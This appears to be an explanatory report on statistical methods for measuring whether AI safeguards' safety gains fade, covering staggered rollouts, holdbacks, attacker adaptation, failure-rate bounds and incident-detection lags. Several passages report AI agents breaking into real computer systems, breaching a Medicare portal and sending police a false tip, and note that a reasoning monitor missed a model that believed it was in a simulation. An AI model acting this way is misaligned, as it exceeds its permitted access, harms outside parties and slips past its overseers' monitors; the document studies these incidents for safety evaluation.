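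### How much fade the usual analysis can tolerate

Halkiewicz and Alexeev call the limit the *adequacy radius*. They measure how much the effect typically varies around its average over time, as a share of the effect the trial was designed to detect. The radius is the largest variation at which a 95% confidence interval still contains the true average at least 90% of the time.

For the standard regression in an evenly staggered trial that ends with everyone treated, the radius is about 0.12, regardless of the number of groups or periods. In the example, effects of −10 and −2 each lie four away from their midpoint. If the provider had planned to detect a fall of ten, the variation would be four divided by ten, or 0.4, which is more than three times the radius. Adding groups would narrow the provider's interval but would not correct the estimate.

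Checking whether the effect is constant before using the regression offers little protection. Halkiewicz and Alexeev also reanalysed a trial of digital support for tuberculosis patients at 18 health facilities and found no sign that the effect changed over time. But their check had only a 37% chance of detecting variation large enough to halve the confidence interval's coverage.

In the hospital trial, the choice of analysis more than doubled the estimated effect. Two Melbourne hospitals withdrew weekend allied-health services, such as physiotherapy, from 12 wards, two wards at a time. An analysis that assumes a constant effect suggests that patients then stayed about 12% longer. Allowing the effect to change with time since the withdrawal raises the estimate to about 26%, because stays were about 15% longer in the first period but 38% longer in the fifth. The constant-effect estimate was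 too low because the effect grew, and it would be too high if the effect faded.

However, the data can't rule out that the effect depended on the date rather than the time since the services stopped. If it did, the average increase was close to 12% after all.

### Estimating the gain month by month

The remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each month since the change, and to compare each group only with groups that don't have the change yet. In month 2, group A's figure has fallen by ten and group B's has stayed the same, so the first-month effect is −10.

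Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, showed that even when a regression has a separate term for each month, the estimate for one month can pick up effects from other months if groups respond differently. They estimate each group's effects separately, then average them. The survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) explains that their method compares each group with those that never get the change or, if there are none, with the last to get it. A similar method by Callaway and Sant'Anna can use any group still waiting for the change as the comparison.

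These methods can't measure the filter's effect in the second month of the example, because both groups have the filter by then. *Difference in Differences with Time-Varying Covariates* (2022) explains that the analysis drops periods in which everyone has the change, since there is no comparison group. The provider would correctly report that the filter prevented ten harmful answers per 100,000 in its first month, but would have no estimate of how much of that gain remained in the second.

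The approach Kenny and colleagues propose can recover the missing figure if we also assume that the effect depends only on how long a group has had the filter. In month 3, A's rate is eight higher than B's. If the first-month effect is −10 for both groups, the second-month effect must be −2.

That is the right answer here because the example satisfies the assumption. But the same figures would also occur if harmful answers would have risen to 28 in month 3 without the filter. A's filter would then still be preventing ten, and B's would be preventing 18. B's filter could be preventing more because the provider had improved it before giving it to B, as AI companies often do between stages of a release. A third group without the filter would show which explanation is right. If its rate in month 3 was 20, A's gain has faded to two, and if it was 28, the gain is still ten.

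### What it costs to measure fade

If the analysis allows the effect to change over time, a typical stepped-wedge trial needs about 2.5 to 3 times as many people in each group to have the same chance of detecting an average effect, according to calculations in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025).

Effects in later periods are harder to detect. In an example with six starting dates, about 100 people per group and period are enough to detect an effect in the first period after the change, but detecting one in the sixth takes nearly 800, because every group provides data on its first period and only the earliest starters reach the sixth. Extra periods before the first group starts help considerably, while those added after every group has the change help little. A provider that can't run a longer trial might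 therefore start measuring earlier.

A holdback also makes fade easier to measure precisely. Halkiewicz and Alexeev calculate the statistical variance (the square of the standard error) for a trial with 24 groups and five periods. When every group gets the change, allowing the effect to vary multiplies the variance by 2.27. Leaving four groups on a waiting list reduces that multiplier to 1.52 without speeding up the rollout to the others. The most precise designs leave 11 to 13 of the 24 groups waiting. A provider might refuse to leave half its users without a safeguard, but holding back even one group in six improves precision considerably.

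### Separating habit from a changing world

A holdback can show that a gain has shrunk without showing why. Attackers may have improved, or the people who rely on the safeguard may have become careless. In July 2026 Wang and Baiocchi proposed the *stepped double wedge*, a design to separate such causes. They developed it for tools that advise human decision-makers, such as doctors.

The design staggers withdrawals as well as starts. People are randomly assigned to have the tool throughout, never have it, get it partway through or lose it partway through. Comparing these groups month by month gives the immediate, habituation and skilling effects described earlier. The withdrawals are needed to measure the skilling effect, which is visible only in people who have just lost the tool.

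In the earlier example, where staff check an AI system's answers, a filter at first cut the share of mistakes that reached customers by 18 percentage points. Suppose that by month six it cuts the share by 10 points for teams that have just received it, but by only 4 points for teams that have had it from the start.

The gain has shrunk by 14 points. The new teams show eight points of that loss too, so those eight must come from something other than experience with the filter, such as mistakes that are harder to catch. The other six come from habituation. Retraining the staff might recover those six points, but the provider would probably have to improve the filter to recover the eight.

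Wang and Baiocchi show that switching a tool on or off at random for each decision gives a biased answer if using the tool on one case changes how people handle the next. For the same reason, a chatbot provider should randomize by user instead of by conversation, since a safeguard in one conversation may change how someone behaves in a later one without it.

The double wedge needs many participants. As the trial gets longer, a growing share of them start or stop using the tool partway through, which leaves fewer for measuring the total effect. When participants are scarce, it may be better to give half of them the tool throughout and the other half nothing. This measures the total effect more precisely but doesn't show why it changed.

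Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the tool stays the same throughout the trial and that one person's use of it doesn't affect anyone else's decisions. They exclude many language models from the design's scope. A chatbot provider would have to freeze its safeguard for months to meet the first assumption, and attackers who exchange methods would violate the second.

### When attackers learn or move

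Attackers can break the comparison in any of these designs, because what happens to one group can affect another. Statisticians call this *interference*.

An experiment on Instagram shows how quickly attackers can notice a safeguard that covers only some accounts. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven et al., 2018) studied services that sell likes and followers, mostly by operating their customers' accounts. The researchers divided accounts into ten equal groups. For six weeks in 2017, Instagram blocked excessive follows from one group, removed those from another a day after they were made, and took no action against a third.

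The services reacted to the blocking immediately. One of them, Boostgram, cut its follows to below the level that triggered blocking, then kept testing that limit. The countermeasures affected at most 20% of each service's customers, so a small rollout was enough to alert the attackers. The researchers had expected the services to learn from blocking what Instagram could detect, so they also included delayed removal, which is harder to notice.

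Attackers who react can bias the measured gain in either direction. Suppose that half of all accounts have a filter, and that without it every account would produce 20 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations:

| What attackers do | Rate with filter | Rate without filter | Measured gain | Gain if everyone had the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't react | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Move half of their blocked attempts to unfiltered accounts | 10 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
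| Give up on unfiltered accounts too | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Learn to get round the filter | 14 | 20 | 6 | 2 |

The measured gain overstates the filter's effect when attackers move to unfiltered accounts. If they moved all their blocked attempts, the measured gain would be 20 even though the filter had prevented no harm. If attackers instead give up everywhere, the measured gain understates the filter's effect, because harm through the unfiltered accounts falls too.

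Attackers' learning can make a staggered rollout overstate or understate a filter's gain. The last row assumes that attackers learn faster when more of them meet the filter, so a small trial overstates how much of the gain would remain after a full release. But groups that get the filter later may receive one that attackers have already beaten, so their first month would understate the filter's initial gain if everyone had received it at once.

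A staggered rollout can help reveal interference between groups. If the rate in unfiltered accounts climbs as the filter's coverage increases from 5% to 50%, attackers are probably moving to those accounts. Boyarsky and colleagues use the growing share of treated users to work out how the groups affect one another. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) offers a test that companies can add to their existing experiment systems without knowing in advance how the groups might interact.

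A general rise in attacks during the rollout could look like attackers moving between groups. A provider could reduce this risk by expanding the filter at different times in different countries, but determined attackers can often open accounts in more than one country.

### When a second safeguard arrives

Providers often add another safeguard before they have finished measuring the first. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make the separate effects impossible to recover. Suppose every group gets a filter in its first month and stricter instructions for the model in its second. The filter prevents ten harmful answers in the first month, and the two safeguards together prevent eight in the second. The filter's effect may have faded to two while the instructions prevented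 six, or the filter may still be preventing ten while the instructions cause two additional harmful answers.

A provider can separate the effects by giving some groups the filter first and others the instructions first, as long as neither measure changes how well the other works. This takes more groups. *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (Levy and Yamal, 2026) finds that a trial of several measures may need several times as many groups if the effects change with time.

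Sigerson and colleagues report that during a long-term holdback, companies may keep updating the version everyone else receives, so after a year the comparison measures the combined effect of all the updates. That could show whether a company's safety work as a whole was still reducing harm, but it wouldn't support a claim about the filter the experiment began with.

### Leaving people without a safeguard

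A provider that believes a safeguard works needs a good reason to withhold it from anyone. Kenny and colleagues (2021) explain that researchers often choose a stepped wedge design because everyone eventually gets the treatment, or because they can't deliver it to everyone at once. If a hospital has only one training team, some wards must wait anyway, and drawing lots is a fair way to decide which.

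A software company usually has no such limit, because it can switch on a filter for everybody in an afternoon. Delay is easier to defend when the company would have released the change gradually anyway to catch faults, or when it doesn't know whether the change does more good than harm. For example, a filter might stop people in distress from getting any answer.

The harm a holdback allows is easy to estimate. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month, the provider withholds the safeguard from 5% of them, and the safeguard prevents ten harmful answers per 100,000 conversations. The holdback then allows five extra harmful answers a month, or 60 in a year if the gain lasts. If the gain halves every two months, the total is about 14. A holdback therefore does most harm when the safeguard works best, so the provider should decide in advance how much evidence would be enough to end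 it. A smaller holdback would do less harm, but with so few cases the provider would also learn less.

Whether a staggered rollout is justified depends more on the type of harm than on the number of cases. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality filters probably exposed people to more clickbait, and Instagram's untreated accounts could keep sending unwanted follows. Most people would accept those harms for a few weeks of useful evidence. It is much harder to justify randomly leaving some suicidal users with a chatbot the company believes is more likely to answer them badly.

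For safeguards against weapons misuse, a holdback would also create a security hole. If 5% of accounts had no filter, an attacker who opened 20 accounts would get one unfiltered account on average, and one might be enough. The provider could instead run the comparison in the laboratory, using an unfiltered copy of the system that the public can't access. Each month, it could hire new testers and randomly assign them to attack either that copy or the filtered one. This would show whether the filter still slowed skilled attackers, but not how ordinary users' habits had changed.

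### The designs compared

| | Before-after comparison | Staggered rollout to everyone | Long-term holdback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider compares | The same users or system before and after | Groups with the change and groups still waiting | Groups with and without the change throughout |
| Events that affect everyone equally | Can look like a gain or hide one | Cancel out while some groups are waiting | Cancel out for as long as the holdback lasts |
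| Gain in the first month | Convincing if large and sudden | Well measured with enough groups | Well measured with enough users |
| Gain after everyone else has the change | Depends on a projection of the earlier trend | No untreated comparison | Measured directly |
| Main risk when the gain fades | Unrelated changes hide the fade | A constant-effect regression overstates the gain | Later updates get mixed in with the original change |
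| If attackers move to unprotected accounts | No such accounts within the service | Overstates the gain during the rollout | Overstates the gain throughout |
| Who goes without the safeguard | Nobody, after launch | Later groups, temporarily | The holdback group, for the whole period |

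## How much use must be observed, and how late harm is noticed

A holdback preserves the comparison, but it reveals little if failures are rare in both groups. Suppose two companies each report six months without a dangerous answer, one across 3 million relevant conversations and the other across 3,000. At the usual 95% confidence level, the first record rules out any rate above one in a million, while the second rules out only rates above one in 1,000.

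### What a clean record can prove

If each conversation independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The earlier limits from expert testing come from the same rule, with n counting hours instead of conversations.

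A provider needs 600,000 relevant conversations without a dangerous answer to show that its chatbot gives such answers in fewer than one in 200,000. A provider with a million relevant conversations a month would reach that number in 18 days, while one with 20,000 a month would need two and a half years.

Even a chatbot that is safer than the limit will often fail this test, because one dangerous answer is enough to spoil the record:

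| True rate of dangerous answers | Expected number in 600,000 conversations | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 400,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.6 | 55% |
| 1 in 6 million | 0.1 | 90% |

A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in one of every 400,000 conversations is twice as safe as it needs to be, yet it passes a test that allows no failures only 22% of the time. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer. Allowing up to 12 dangerous answers in 3.9 million conversations gives the same 95% assurance, and this chatbot would pass about four times in five, but the test requires more than six times as much use.

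The provider has to choose the number of conversations in advance. If it instead restarts the count after each failure and announces success when the count reaches 600,000, it will eventually succeed with any chatbot. At a true failure rate of exactly one in 200,000, it would take 3.8 million conversations on average to get 600,000 in a row without a failure, which is under four months at a million a month.

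The rule also assumes that the provider would have noticed a failure. If its monitors catch only half of all dangerous answers, it needs 1.2 million apparently clean conversations. Monitors can also miss the worst cases. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises that were meant to be offline. New monitors that the company later tested, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident that worried it most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to treat the harm as unreal.

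Conversations may also not be independent. If 600 people have 1,000 conversations each, and the risk depends mostly on who is talking, the evidence is closer to 600 independent cases than to 600,000.

### Detecting a halving, and then a fade

To show a reduction in harm, rather than a rate below some limit, a provider has to compare two counts. Suppose there are two equally large groups of users, and the group without a new filter has 20 harmful events a month while the group with it has 10. The usual standard is 80% *power*, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

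Analysts normally work with the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, because its variance is easy to approximate. If a group has a events a month, the logarithm of its count after m months has a variance of about 1/(am). For two groups with a and b events a month, the number of months needed is

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/a + 1/b) / (ln(a/b))²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 20 and 10 events a month, this gives 7.85 × 0.15/0.48, or about 2.5 months.

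Now suppose the filter's gain later shrinks from 50% to 25%, so that the protected group has 15 events a month while the other group still has 20. To detect the fade, the provider must compare the ratio in an early window with the ratio in a later one. On the logarithmic scale the change is ln(15/20) − ln(10/20), which equals ln 1.5, or 0.405. All four counts contribute to the variance:

m = 7.85 × (1/20 + 1/10 + 1/20 + 1/15) / 0.405² ≈ 12.7

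That is 12.7 months in each window, or more than two years in total. Detecting the fade takes longer because the change is smaller and the comparison involves four noisy counts instead of two. The provider needs about 830 harmful events to detect the fade, compared with about 74 to detect the original halving.

Traffic matters more than patience here. The times shrink or grow in proportion to the number of events:

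| Harmful events a month without the filter | Time to detect a 50% gain | Time in each window to detect a fall from 50% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 10.6 years |
| 20 | 2.5 months | 12.7 months |
| 200 | 1 week | 5.5 weeks |

A provider that compared two windows of only 2.5 months would have a 23% chance of detecting this fade. Even if half the gain had gone, the provider would probably find no statistically significant decline, and could truthfully report that.

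These calculations assume equal groups. If the provider leaves only 5% of the same users without the filter as a holdback, that group has two events a month, and detecting the halving takes about nine months. Detecting the fade would require each window to last more than four years, so a small holdback is much better for detecting a filter's initial effect than for detecting a later decline in that effect.

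The formula is approximate, and it is rough when a group has fewer than about ten events. It also treats events as independent. One jailbreak shared on a forum could cause a dozen events in a weekend, and if such clusters double the variance of the counts, they double the required time. The formula also assumes steady rates within each window. If the gain halved every two months, most of it would disappear before a 12.7-month window ended, and the early window would average months with a large gain and months with little. The calculation suits a gain that holds for a year and then drops to a lower level. To detect a gain that fades quickly, the provider needs more traffic rather than longer windows.

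### Why checking every month raises the bar

Few companies would wait 2.5 months without looking at the figures, but testing for a difference at each look makes a false positive more likely. If a filter does nothing and the provider tests once, at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is 5%. If the provider tests ten times at regular intervals, using all the data so far each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

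The remedy is a stricter threshold. With ten checks, the provider can keep the overall risk at 5% by requiring a significance level of about 1% each time, or by requiring overwhelming evidence at the early checks and a significance level of about 4% at the last. The second method hardly lengthens the study but makes an early announcement difficult unless the effect is enormous. Either way, the provider has to choose the schedule before it sees the results.

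Stopping at the first good result also exaggerates the gain. If the filter really cuts harm by 30%, from 20 events a month to 14, the first month's data will be statistically significant only if they show a fall of roughly half or more. A company that announces success that month will therefore overstate the reduction.

A provider can reasonably investigate on weak evidence that a safety gain is fading, but require strong evidence before claiming a gain. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a false claim of success may lead the company to relax another protection.

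### Safeguards that have not failed yet

Counting events works when a safeguard fails often. When the main concern is the first failure, such as the first successful bypass of a patch, the provider wants to know how long its patches usually last. Some patches will still be working when the provider does the calculation, and it may have replaced others before anyone bypassed them. Statisticians call these observations *censored*, because the provider knows only that the time to failure is longer than the time observed.

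Survival analysis uses these cases without pretending to know when they would have failed. The standard method, the *Kaplan-Meier estimator*, multiplies together the chances of getting through each moment at which a failure occurred:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all failure times up to t

Here S(t) is the estimated share of safeguards that last longer than t, d is the number that fail at a given time, and n is the number still working and under observation just before that time.

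Suppose a provider has made six patches. Three failed, after one, three and five months. The provider replaced a fourth after two months while it was still working, and the last two are still working after six months. Five of the six patches lasted past month one. Four were still under observation at month three, and three of them lasted past it. Two of those three lasted past month five. The estimated share of patches that last more than five months is therefore 5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3, or about 42%.

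The estimated median time to failure is five months. Averaging only the failures would give three months, which is too pessimistic because it ignores every patch that held. With six patches, neither figure is precise.

The method assumes that providers replace patches for reasons unrelated to how soon the patches would have failed. If a provider replaces patches when it hears that someone is close to breaking them, it removes the weakest ones from the count just before they would have failed, and the method overestimates how long patches last.

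### Attempts are not months

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, May 2026) applied the same estimator to three small language models. Topol sent each model 60 prompts from HarmBench, a public test set of harmful requests. Each prompt was repeated unchanged up to ten times, stopping at the first answer that another AI model judged harmful. "Time" in this study means the number of attempts.

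| Model | Prompts with no harmful answer after 5 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini (Microsoft) | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B (Alibaba) | 97% | 93% |

Phi-3 Mini was clearly weaker than the other two, while the difference between Llama and Qwen could easily be chance.

The study's median times are less useful. For Llama 3.2, the reported median is two attempts, but 90% of prompts had still not produced a harmful answer after ten, so the true median must be more than ten. The reported figure apparently counts only the prompts that succeeded, an error that survival analysis is meant to prevent.

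Phi-3 Mini's chance of giving a first harmful answer averaged about 11% per attempt over the first five attempts and about 3% over the next five. This drop is better explained by differences between the prompts. Those that drew harmful answers more easily dropped out early, leaving the harder ones. Topol describes the early attempts as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken, but every attempt began a new conversation, so earlier attempts could not have weakened them. A provider could make the same mistake with patches. If the patches' failure rate falls over a year, the surviving ones may simply have been strong from the start.

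Grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. The judging model agreed with human labels in 76.5% of 749 test cases. A trial ends at the first answer marked as harmful, so if a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, almost 10% of prompts that received only safe answers would seem to fail within ten attempts. About the same share failed with Llama 3.2.

Time can also be measured in conversation turns. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) follows conversations with nine models over 36,951 turns and records when a model first gives an inconsistent answer. Abrupt changes of subject sharply increased the risk of inconsistency. The researchers also built a monitor that flagged most failing conversations several turns before the failure, which would be early enough to prevent some kinds of harm.

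Converting any of these results into a monitoring window in months requires an estimate of how often people attempt attacks. If each attempt against a patch has a 1% chance of success, the patch has about an even chance of surviving 69 attempts. Reaching 69 attempts takes about ten months at seven attempts a month and about a day at 70 a day.

### Harm that surfaces months later

All the calculations so far assume that the provider knows about each harmful event as soon as it happens. Two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take to find out.

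On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. According to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

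In the second incident, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) explains that the model's instructions ruled out logging in or making purchases but didn't mention submitting forms. The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable, though by the dates they gave it was closer to twelve weeks.

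| | Medicare breach | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company aware | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Company told the agency affected | 10 September | 7 October |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

The second case did limited damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases of this kind that Anthropic has found had minimal real-world impact. But because the tip was filtered out, nobody at the police department had a reason to investigate, and the incident stayed hidden until Anthropic searched its own records.

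Both incidents happened while the companies were using or testing their own systems, with access to the full records. Two cases can't establish a typical lag, and the press had more reason to report slow discoveries than quick ones. A customer who gets a dangerous answer might complain the same day. But if the harm happens outside the conversation, or the customer doesn't recognise it, the provider may never find out. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information as one obstacle to monitoring.

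Lags this long use up most of the time available to a provider that relies on quick repairs. In the earlier simulation, risk crossed the threshold three months after a jailbreak appeared. A provider that took 72 days to notice, as Anthropic did with the false tip, would have less than three weeks left to respond.

Searching old records can also miss incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three of the four break-ins after scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. The search had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. It then ran a preliminary scan of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. This is reassuring, but 481 million is the wrong number to use in the rule of three, because many of those runs may have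 had no internet access, which would have made this kind of incident impossible.

### Why the latest weeks look safest

A detection lag creates a false downward trend, because the provider has had less time to discover recent events than older ones. Suppose a chatbot causes 40 harmful events every month. The provider finds 30% of them by the end of the month in which they happen, 60% a month later, 90% a month after that, and the rest by the end of the following month. In early May it introduces a safeguard that does nothing. This is what it sees at the end of June:

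| Month of the event | Events known so far | Share normally found by now | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| April | 36 | 90% | 40 |
| May | 24 | 60% | 40 |
| June | 12 | 30% | 40 |

A comparison of April with June shows a 67% fall in harm, all of it due to the lag. The correction is to divide each month's count by the share of events that the provider normally finds in that time:

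Estimated events = events known so far / share normally found by now

The corrected figures for recent months are uncertain because they rest on few events. With 12 known events in June, the 95% range for the true monthly average is roughly 21 to 70, even if the 30% is exactly right. If the provider knows of no events in June, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic. It is safer to use the rule of three, whose upper limit of three events becomes ten when divided by 30%.

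To estimate what share of harmful events is found within a given time, a provider should use events old enough that nearly all that will ever be found already have been. Using recent events would make it underestimate the delay, because any June event it knows about at the end of June must have been found within a month. Even with old events, the estimate leaves out those that nobody ever finds, and no correction based on past discoveries can account for them.

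The lag can also change. If a provider introduces better monitoring along with a new safeguard, it may find 60% of events in the first month instead of 30%. The number of known events would then double even if actual harm stayed the same, and a useful safeguard could appear to have failed. Large reviews of old records, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, can also make harm seem to rise unless the company counts each event by the date it happened.

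A holdback removes much of this problem. If the provider discovers events equally quickly in both groups, it might know of 12 in one and 6 in the other at the end of the first month, and the ratio is still correct, though the smaller counts make it less precise. The ratio is wrong if the safeguard affects discovery, as when a filter flags suspicious conversations for human review only in the protected group.

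Without a correction, the provider can leave out the most recent months. In this example, it would wait two months after each month ends, by which time 90% of that month's events would have surfaced. A halving that takes 2.5 months of events to detect would then take about 4.5 months to report.

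## What monitoring window each kind of claim should state

The main AI rules in Europe and California require companies to monitor, report and review, sometimes by a fixed date, but they set no minimum observation period before a company can claim that a change made its system safer. If a provider needs 4.5 months to confirm that harm has halved, these rules wouldn't stop it from announcing the reduction sooner.

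### What the rules require

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act sets the longest period. The current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page, requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse data on them "throughout their lifetime" to check that they still meet the Act's requirements. A system could meet those requirements for years without anyone knowing whether a particular filter had reduced harm.

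Each provider writes its own monitoring plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, and could use them to suggest how long to observe a change before relying on it. The 2026 amendments to the Act also postponed the high-risk rules, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The EU also has a voluntary code for companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask these companies to reassess their safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. Those reasons include safeguards that "have become or are likely to become materially less effective", so evidence that a safety gain is fading should prompt an early review. But 12 months is the maximum time between reviews, so a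 company could claim a gain on the first day and still comply.

The code's deadlines for incidents are much shorter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports can reveal that a safeguard failed, but not how often it worked, because they don't count the attempts it stopped.

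California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. METR also found that nine of 12 companies' policies covered when or how often to test their models. A company can follow its testing schedule without making a comparison that shows what a safeguard achieved.

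Rao and colleagues report that experts haven't agreed on whether to re-evaluate on set dates or after certain events. NIST's *New Report* page, which summarises their work, lists the right cadence as an open question.

### Eighteen months or 10,000 patients

US drug regulation once had a fixed monitoring window. In 2007 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review reports of side effects 18 months after approving a drug or after 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later.

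Each half of that rule makes up for a weakness in the other. A popular drug may reach 10,000 patients within weeks, before anyone has taken it long enough to develop a slow side effect. A drug for a rare disease may have only 200 patients after 18 months. If none of the 200 has had a particular side effect, the risk could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three. With 10,000 patients, that upper limit falls to about 0.03%, assuming doctors would have reported every case.

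AI providers can also have too short a monitoring period or too few relevant conversations. A very large provider might see 10,000 relevant conversations in a day, but they would be little evidence of whether attackers will get around a filter next month. The operator in the earlier example, with about one relevant message a month, would need more than 800 years to see 10,000.

Congress repealed the rule in 2016. FDA's *Drug and Biologics Safety Surveillance Best Practice Statement* explains that the reviews largely duplicated the agency's existing work, and that many drugs for rare diseases never reached 10,000 patients. Because the rule said "whichever is later", the reviews for those drugs never came due. A small AI operator should therefore be free to publish what its data can support, such as an upper limit on its failure rate, without waiting for a total it will never reach.

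FDA now monitors drugs according to their risk. FDA (2024) advises its staff to read new reports on a new drug every week for three years, then focus on side effects of particular concern and search the whole record for patterns at least once a year. An older drug gets the same three years of close attention when FDA approves a new form, use or patient group that raises safety concerns.

### Checking the safety measure itself

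Drug surveillance mostly looks for harm from a product. A closer parallel to an AI safeguard is the special programme that the FDA can require for a drug with serious risks. It might allow only trained doctors to prescribe the drug, or require a laboratory test before each prescription.

Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the drug company must assess the programme within 18 months, within three years, and in the seventh year. Each assessment must state how far the programme is meeting its goals. The government can end the assessments after three years if it decides the company is managing the risks adequately. A new use for the drug generally requires a fresh assessment. Patients have the protection from the start, while evidence that it works accumulates.

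Even these periods can be too short to find most problems. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on limited evidence, between 2011 and 2020. For 36 of them, the agency later took a safety action such as adding a warning. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years, and for a quarter of the 36 it was at least 3.8 years.

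A single review at 18 months would have come before at least half of those first actions. Drugs approved on limited evidence probably have more late safety problems than others, and FDA may have acted long after the first patients were harmed. But the figures are a good reason to treat a review date as a time to look again, rather than the date a product becomes safe.

The type of harm can also determine how long monitoring must run. According to OpenJurist's *21 USC 360l*, the US government can order more than 36 months of surveillance for a medical device used in children if 36 months is too short to show the device's effect on their growth. Growth takes years, so a six-month study would be too short however many children it included.

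### When a new version arrives first

An AI company may replace its model before even a three-month window ends. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) call a product that changes in this way a "moving intervention" in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*. They ran a four-week randomised trial of Medly, an AI tutor, with science pupils in English secondary schools. Pupils with access scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than those who revised in their usual way (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48).

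Medly paid for the trial, and 31% of the pupils didn't take the final test, so Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary. They propose repeating short randomised trials as the product changes, recording which version each trial tested, and combining the results. A consistent benefit across several versions would be better evidence about the next version than a single long trial of a version that no longer exists.

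This is a good way to find out whether a company's general method works, but it can't measure how a gain fades beyond the length of each trial. Ten four-week trials provide forty weeks of data, but none of it covers a user's fifth week. To measure that, a provider would need to keep some of the same users in the comparison from one version to the next.

Harrison and colleagues also argue that some parts of a product change more slowly than others. An AI tutor's underlying model might change every few months, while its way of giving feedback lasts longer and its educational purpose longer still. Evidence about the feedback could then remain useful after the model changes.

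That reasoning probably works better for ordinary users than for attackers. If a chatbot responds to signs of distress by asking a question and suggesting local help, a new model that does the same may help people about as much. But attackers exploit the details of a particular model and its filters, and those details change fastest, so a safeguard can lose its resistance to attack even if its name and purpose stay the same.

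### When evidence carries over

The EU code lets companies reuse some evidence. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes at once. If the company can show that the most capable model is safe and gives the other two similar protections, it has very little extra to do for them. Reusing evidence this way is reasonable for dangers that come from a model's abilities, since a weaker model can usually do less damage. It is less convincing for jailbreak resistance, because a smaller model may be easier to jailbreak. The evidence also can't be reused this way for a more capable successor.

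Companies can also set a threshold for how much change requires new tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), in November 2025 Anthropic ran its full tests for dangerous abilities after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of further fine-tuning. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods.

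Those triggers suit a test of what a model can do, but they would miss many changes to its safeguards, since a company can loosen a filter in an afternoon without any training. The EU code's list of possible triggers is broader and includes giving more users access or the model new tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must also repeat the code's full risk assessment before a significant update.

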